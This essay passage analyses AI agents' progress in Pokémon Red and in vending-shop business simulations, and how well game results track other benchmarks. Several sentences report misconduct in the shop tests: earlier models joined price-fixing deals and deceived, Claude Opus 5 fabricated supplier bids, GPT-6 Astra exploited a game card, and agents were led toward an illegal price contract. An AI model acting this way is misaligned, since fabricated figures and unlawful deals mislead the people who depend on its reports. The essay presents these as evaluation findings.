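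These were two of the releases that got no further in Pokémon Red than 3.7 Sonnet had. The shop's software improved at the same time as the models, so the comparison can't show whether the models made progress that the game missed. Anthropic had also seen exactly where Claude went wrong in the shop and added a check there. Zhang similarly gave Gemini a route-finder for Rocket Hideout. A company with a repetitive business can add fixes like these for most of its common mistakes, but this is much harder to do for a job that happens once.

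The shop still needed a great deal of human help. People had to stock the shelves and also step in when customers talked the agents into bad decisions. Claude and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such deals. Futurism reports that a version of the shop in the Wall Street Journal's offices started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Characters in Pokémon rarely try to talk the player into bad decisions, so this problem was hard to foresee from the streams.

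Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* also describes a harder version of the simulated business, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, customers demanding refunds, and deliveries that come late or never. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. A slide from a talk by Petersson, which AI Engineer (2026) reproduces, lists about 2,000 turns for this version and 175 or fewer for the other tests.

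Claude Opus 4.6 did best when it came out in early 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that by August, Claude Opus 5 had set a record with an average of $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly six times as much. The comparison is rough, because TechRepublic describes Opus 5's run as competitive and the human figure may assume a business without rivals. Still, Opus 5 reached its average over a year with late deliveries, so it presumably wasn't abandoning its business whenever an order failed to arrive, as agents often did in 2025.

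The scores are a poor measure of how steadily a model works, though, because they depend partly on how willing it is to cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors but behaved better. It took part in fewer price-fixing deals, and the testers found none of the deception they had seen in earlier models. Opus 5 made up supplier bids while setting the record.

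*AutoVend* (2026) surveys tests that other researchers have since built around a supermarket and several kinds of online shop. Shops suit these tests because a bad order keeps costing money long after the agent has placed it.

### What the stalls of 2025 predicted

The essay on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's third attempt at Pokémon described the stalls as a sign that dependable agents were still far off. One commenter on the stream predicted instead that a model would finish the game within three months and that disappointed people would have to change their minds again. Gemini finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue that May, roughly on the commenter's schedule, and Claude took another year.

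The vending runs show that agents did fall into loops outside the game in 2025, as predicted, but by mid-2026 the prediction had become a bad guide to engineering work. Before their study, Kirgis and colleagues asked collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy what they expected from current agents. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about loops expected the agent to get into a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Instead, the agents worked out why four rented machines kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only problem that needed a person to fix it was a bug in OpenClaw itself.

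The forecast was wrong if it meant that agents wouldn't soon be useful for long programming tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour. By May, METR was reporting at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about the most that METR's tasks can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May.

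These figures are compatible with the failures. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, where a model can usually run its code and see what breaks, and *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that the trend transfers only partly to general computer use. Anthropic's figure is self-reported and measures who wrote the code, not who chose the task or noticed that an approach was hopeless. Opus 4.8, for example, wrote all the code for two research projects without help, and both failed.

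If the forecast was about dependability without supervision, it has held up better. The best score on the office tasks was one in five, the shop needed people to step in, and neither research agent abandoned a failing plan. The problem that viewers called executive function still seemed to be present in the summer of 2026, though it now affected broader decisions. In 2025 it kept models from getting out of a cave, while a year later models could carry out most of the steps in a week's work but could still misjudge whether the work was worth finishing.

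The forecast would have been more accurate if it had excluded programming and warned only about research and about forms that are accepted whether or not they are correct. Kirgis and colleagues had earlier asked an agent like those in their research study, running on Opus 4.6, to build an iPhone app, and it built and released one on its own. But in early 2025, the same stalls looked equally good as evidence that Claude couldn't do long programming jobs, and viewers could not have known from the stream that this prediction would be the first to fail.

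## Whether game results move with other measures of ability

To make a forecast from the Claude stream of early 2025, a viewer needed to know which other results usually go with progress in a game. A stall in Pokémon, for example, is evidence of weaker programming ability only if models that get further in the game also tend to program better.

A game is a useful indicator if it ranks models much as other tests do, because people can then watch the game instead of running those tests. It is more useful if it ranks models differently because it requires an ability the other tests miss. But luck can also produce a different ranking, so the difference has to appear again in another run, another game or a job to show that it reflects such an ability.

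Designers of game tests often hope to find such an ability, partly because fixed tests distinguish leading models less well as scores approach the maximum (*Game Arena*, 2026).

Ordinary tests also agree with one another fairly well. Epoch AI compared about 15 benchmarks in pairs, using only pairs with at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for tests in the same field, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for tests in different fields. A game that correlates with other tests at about 0.7 therefore agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other.

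### Four Claude models on two scales

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a good measure to compare with Pokémon Red results because METR has tested several of the Claude models that played the game.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Change in horizon | Furthest point in Pokémon Red | Pace in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | | Third badge | 78 hours in Mt. Moon on one run |
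| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes | × 1.7 | No further | Fewer steps to the same places |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | × 3.2 | Victory Road, with all eight badges | About 1,000 steps through Mt. Moon |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | × 2.3 | Victory Road | A seventh of Opus 4.5's steps to get there |

The first three horizons come from METR's January 2026 table. That March, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR corrected its calculation, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% reduction would put Opus 4.5's horizon at 256 minutes, making the rise from Opus 4 smaller and the rise to Opus 4.6 larger, but the order of the models would stay the same. The figure for Opus 4.6 is more recent than the January table, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

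The horizon and Claude's progress in the game rose together only once, between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, when the horizon roughly tripled and Claude got past Rocket Hideout and Erika's gym and won five more badges. At the other two releases, the horizon rose by two-thirds and then more than doubled, but Claude got no further in the game.

Pace in the game followed the horizon better, since each model reached the same places in fewer steps than the one before. Excluding Opus 4.5's two longest stalls, Opus 4.6 was perhaps 1.3 to 2.3 times as fast as Opus 4.5, which is closer to the change in the horizon. But each model had only one main run, so the resemblance could easily be a coincidence.

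Game results probably move in jumps because a single obstacle can hide other improvements. Epoch AI describes a similar property of ordinary benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one general score, and an S-shaped curve fitted to each benchmark predicts a model's result from that score. When the curve is steep, a small gain in general ability takes models from failing to passing, so the benchmark separates models only within a narrow range. Erika's gym seems to have had a steep curve, with every Claude model before Opus 4.5 on the failing side. METR's tasks vary widely in length and difficulty, so a small improvement nearly always shows up on some of them.

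### Why rising together proves little

Across the four models in the table, the rank correlation between METR's horizons and the furthest point reached in Pokémon is 0.89, even though the furthest point did not advance at two of the three later releases. Release date predicts the order of METR's horizons better, with a rank correlation of 1.

Almost every measure of AI ability has risen in this period. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has gone up by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without built-in reasoning. Two tests will correlate strongly if newer models do better on both and the models come from a long enough period, even if the tests have nothing else in common.

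A simple formula shows how strongly. Let *T* be the spread in scores that comes from some models being newer than others, and *σ* the spread from everything else. If *T* and *σ* are the same for both tests, and the "everything else" on one test is unrelated to that on the other, the correlation between the tests is

*r* = *T*² / (*T*² + *σ*²).

For models released over several years, *T* might be three times *σ*, which gives *r* = 0.9. For models released within a few months of one another, *T* might be half of *σ*, which gives *r* = 0.2. Both cases use the same tests, which have no particular skill in common.

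Epoch AI gives METR's time horizons as an example of this problem. The time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other tests.

Statisticians can try to remove the effect of time with a partial correlation, which asks how closely two measures agree once a third has been taken into account. If *g* is the game, *h* the horizon and *d* the release date, it is

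*r*(*g*,*h* given *d*) = (*r*₍gh₎ − *r*₍gd₎*r*₍hd₎) / √[(1 − *r*₍gd₎²)(1 − *r*₍hd₎²)].

If Pokémon results and the horizon each correlate at 0.9 with release date and at 0.81 with each other, the numerator of their partial correlation controlling for date is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, so release date accounts for all of the correlation between them. For the four Claude models, the partial correlation is undefined, because the horizon correlates perfectly with release date and the formula divides zero by zero. Only models that are out of step with their release dates could show whether Pokémon results and the horizon have anything in common besides a trend over time.

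Still, the later Claude models play Pokémon much better, apparently without special training, so general improvement evidently helps with the game. The table can't show whether a model that is unusually good at the game for its date is also unusually good at other things.

### What the published correlations are worth

Several research groups have compared game scores with other tests across models from different companies, which avoids part of the problem. Liu, Sui and colleagues (2025) at Qingdao Academy studied simple battles in Pokémon Red and report in *PokéAI* that the results follow a chatbot ranking known as LMArena or Chatbot Arena. The ranking comes from a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

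| Game scores | Compared with | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Pokémon battles, Karten and colleagues | 49 standard benchmarks | 16 | At most 0.77 with any benchmark, 0.45 on average |
| Wild battles in Pokémon Red, Liu and colleagues | Chatbot ranking | 5 named | "Strongly" correlated, no coefficient |
| Puzzle and courtroom games, Hu et al. | 20 benchmarks | 8 | Positive for several pairs |
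| 100 games modelled on best-sellers, *AI GameStore* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 7 | 0.94 |
| Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | All those tested | A chart with a trend line, no coefficient |

None of these comparisons includes a full playthrough of a story game. The Pokémon results come from battles, the part of the game Claude handled best, so they don't measure whether a model gets lost in Silph Co.

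#### Pokémon battles

The PokéAgent paper makes the strongest claim that a game measures something new, based on its analysis of competitive battles. The analysis starts from BenchPress, a table of 83 models' scores on 49 benchmarks. Two underlying numbers per model reproduce more than 90% of the variation in that table, and a model's scores on five benchmarks predict the other 44 to within about seven points. Karten and colleagues added battle scores for the 16 models that appeared in both BenchPress and the battles. The same two numbers accounted for only 27% of the variation in battle scores. They conclude that battling is "nearly orthogonal" to standard tests, or almost unrelated to them.

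Battling performance is related to scores on ordinary tests, though it seems less closely related to them than they are to one another. Across 16 models, the average correlation between battling and the benchmarks, ignoring the sign, was 0.45. Chance alone would give about 0.2 if they were unrelated.

Some of the disagreement may also be noise. Judging by the published costs, Claude Opus 4.6 played about 216 games and MiniMax M2.5 about 11 on one of the competition's ladders, where models had extra time to think. A win rate from 11 games can be wrong by 30 percentage points. Karten and colleagues also tried four ways of turning 1.6 million matches into rankings. All four produced the same top three players but different orders from fourth place down, and a rank correlation depends on the whole order. Such noise lowers the correlation between two tests even when they measure the same thing.

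Even so, the order on that ladder is odd. Gemini 3 Flash came third of 14, ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro and of Opus 4.6. Karten and colleagues suggest one reason for such surprises. In most coding and maths benchmarks, a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. In a battle, weaker models often followed a small mistake with worse ones and lost games they could still have won. This is a plausible account of what long games test that those benchmarks don't, and it fits the way a single false note misled Claude for days. It would be more convincing if the models that compounded their mistakes in battle also did so in long office tasks, which nobody has checked.

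Liu and colleagues got the opposite result with much easier battles, in which win rates mostly followed the chatbot ranking. Each model controlled two level-15 Pokémon in Mt. Moon against wild Pokémon averaging about level 8. DeepSeek-V3 won 80.8% of its battles, GPT-4o 80.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75.8%, compared with 86% for an experienced human player. Qwen-3B, a tiny model, did worse than a program choosing valid buttons at random. Claude was the exception, beating some models ranked above it.

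With five models, moving one of them by two places lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.7, so a paper that claims a strong link should report the coefficient. The two studies may not conflict, though, because including a very weak model widens the range of ability and so raises the correlation, as a long period does.

#### Small games

Hu et al. first had to change their setup so that game scores could distinguish between models. When models that can see were given only the game's screen, 40% of their runs did no better than random play, and such scores can't correlate with other measures of ability. With text descriptions of the game and a memory of recent moves, 86.7% of runs beat random play. Hu et al. then found that the ranking of models in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, matched maths and coding tests, while the ranking in the courtroom game Ace Attorney matched a language test. They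 left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much from run to run.

These matches make sense and suggest that each game draws on a mixture of familiar abilities. Hu et al.'s attempt to measure the mixture is less convincing. They predicted each game's ranking from five kinds of benchmark (language, physics, vision, maths and coding). The fit was *r* = 0.93 for Sokoban and between 0.82 and 0.87 for Tetris, Ace Attorney and Candy Crush. But they fitted five weights and a constant to eight models, and an unrestricted fit of that size to random numbers would typically reach about 0.85. Their weights are never negative, which makes an accidental good fit somewhat less likely, but eight models are still far too few. For 2048, a sliding-number puzzle, the fit was only 0.25, although they say maths and coding mainly drive its ranking.

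The highest figure in the table, 0.94, comes from *AI GameStore*, which compared its ranking with a combined score from the company Artificial Analysis. With only seven models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.99, and the researchers call the result preliminary. They also compared separate abilities with existing tests. Physical reasoning agreed best, at 0.90, while memory and learning how a new world works agreed least, at 0.70 and 0.66. Those two abilities matter most in a long playthrough, but seven models are too few to tell 0.66 from 0.90.

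By contrast, *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.37 between models' results in contests modelled on the television series *Squid Game* and their results on Chatbot Arena. The researchers infer that performance under changing, hostile conditions may be largely separate from performance on fixed tests. One contest weakens that inference a little, because it scores the code that a model writes yet also correlated poorly with LiveCodeBench, a coding test. The pressure of the contest might explain the poor correlation, but so might a noisy score.

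#### Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI plots each model's board game score against its Capabilities Index score, with a line showing the game score the index would predict. Models above the line are better at the game than their general ability implies. The plot is more useful than a single correlation coefficient because it shows which models do much better or worse on one measure than on the other.

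Part of the rise from old models to new ones comes from a change in scoring, which affects the slope of the line. Older results that Epoch hasn't rerun use an average of the last games, while newer ones use the better of the last two. The index also includes the game itself, but this should have little effect on the comparison for models that have taken most of the index's many tests.

Among models released close together, game results have sometimes not matched general progress. In its July report, Epoch AI thought GPT-5.2 was plausibly about as good at the game as GPT-5.5, though its estimates were noisy. GPT-6 Astra's distance from the line depends on whether Epoch allows the card that Astra exploited, and Epoch had to make that choice after seeing the result.

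### Comparing models of the same age

Research on poker and similar games has come closest to properly testing whether game results move with other measures of ability. *Game Arena* cites an online experiment in which nine models played about 3,800 hands of no-limit hold'em. Larger models with stronger reasoning tended to do better, which general ability would explain without any special talent for poker.

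*GENSTRAT* (2026) ranked models on one set of strategy games, then tested them on new games, including a board game newly generated by software. The first ranking predicted results on the new games almost perfectly. After controlling for each model's LMArena score, a measure of general ability, the partial rank correlation was still 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 did better in both sets than their LMArena rank suggested, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Qwen 3.5 did worse in both.

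A difference that repeats like this isn't luck, and it doesn't seem to come from models recognising poker, because the ranking held just as well in games further from known poker variants. However, LMArena is a poor stand-in for general reasoning because votes on chatbot answers partly reflect tone and layout. Some of the difference that remains after the adjustment may therefore be reasoning that a broader index would have picked up. The ranking also predicted results only in other strategy games, which doesn't show that it would predict whether a model can run a shop.

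Long games have nothing comparable. The test would be to take models released within a few months of one another, run them in the same harness several times each, and publish a prediction before anyone measures their work on long tasks. The prediction could take the form

later result = *a* + *b* × general index + *c* × game score,

where researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from earlier models. If including the game gives better predictions for the new models than the index does alone, the game adds something. If *c* is close to zero, people might as well read the index.

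The main difficulty is finding enough models. Researchers would need about 30 to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, and no period of a few months produces 30 leading models. They would have to pool several periods and compare each model only with others from the same period. At Qingze Hu's lower estimate of $735 for a full playthrough of FireRed, five runs by each of 30 models would cost about $110,000. Shorter games are cheaper and allow more runs. The hardest setting of Slay the Spire, for instance, already separates two OpenAI models from the rest. Researchers could predict whether that gap will reappear in other long tasks and then test the prediction.

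Two sets of results allow a rough comparison of how much models learn during play. Claude Opus 5.5 gained the most from practice in Earthborne Rangers, but GPT-6 Astra and Qwen 3.8 Max gained slightly more than it did in the invented games of Learn2Play Bench. The differences are small enough that either ranking could be wrong.

Narrower predictions could be tested with fewer models. If poor vision kept Opus 4.6 in Victory Road, as one account of the run has it, the model should also have done badly for its date on tests of fine visual detail, but not on long text-only tasks. If it mainly failed to reason from what it saw, as another viewer thought, it should have had trouble with both. Researchers could have run both kinds of test during the months Opus 4.6 spent on the boulder puzzles.
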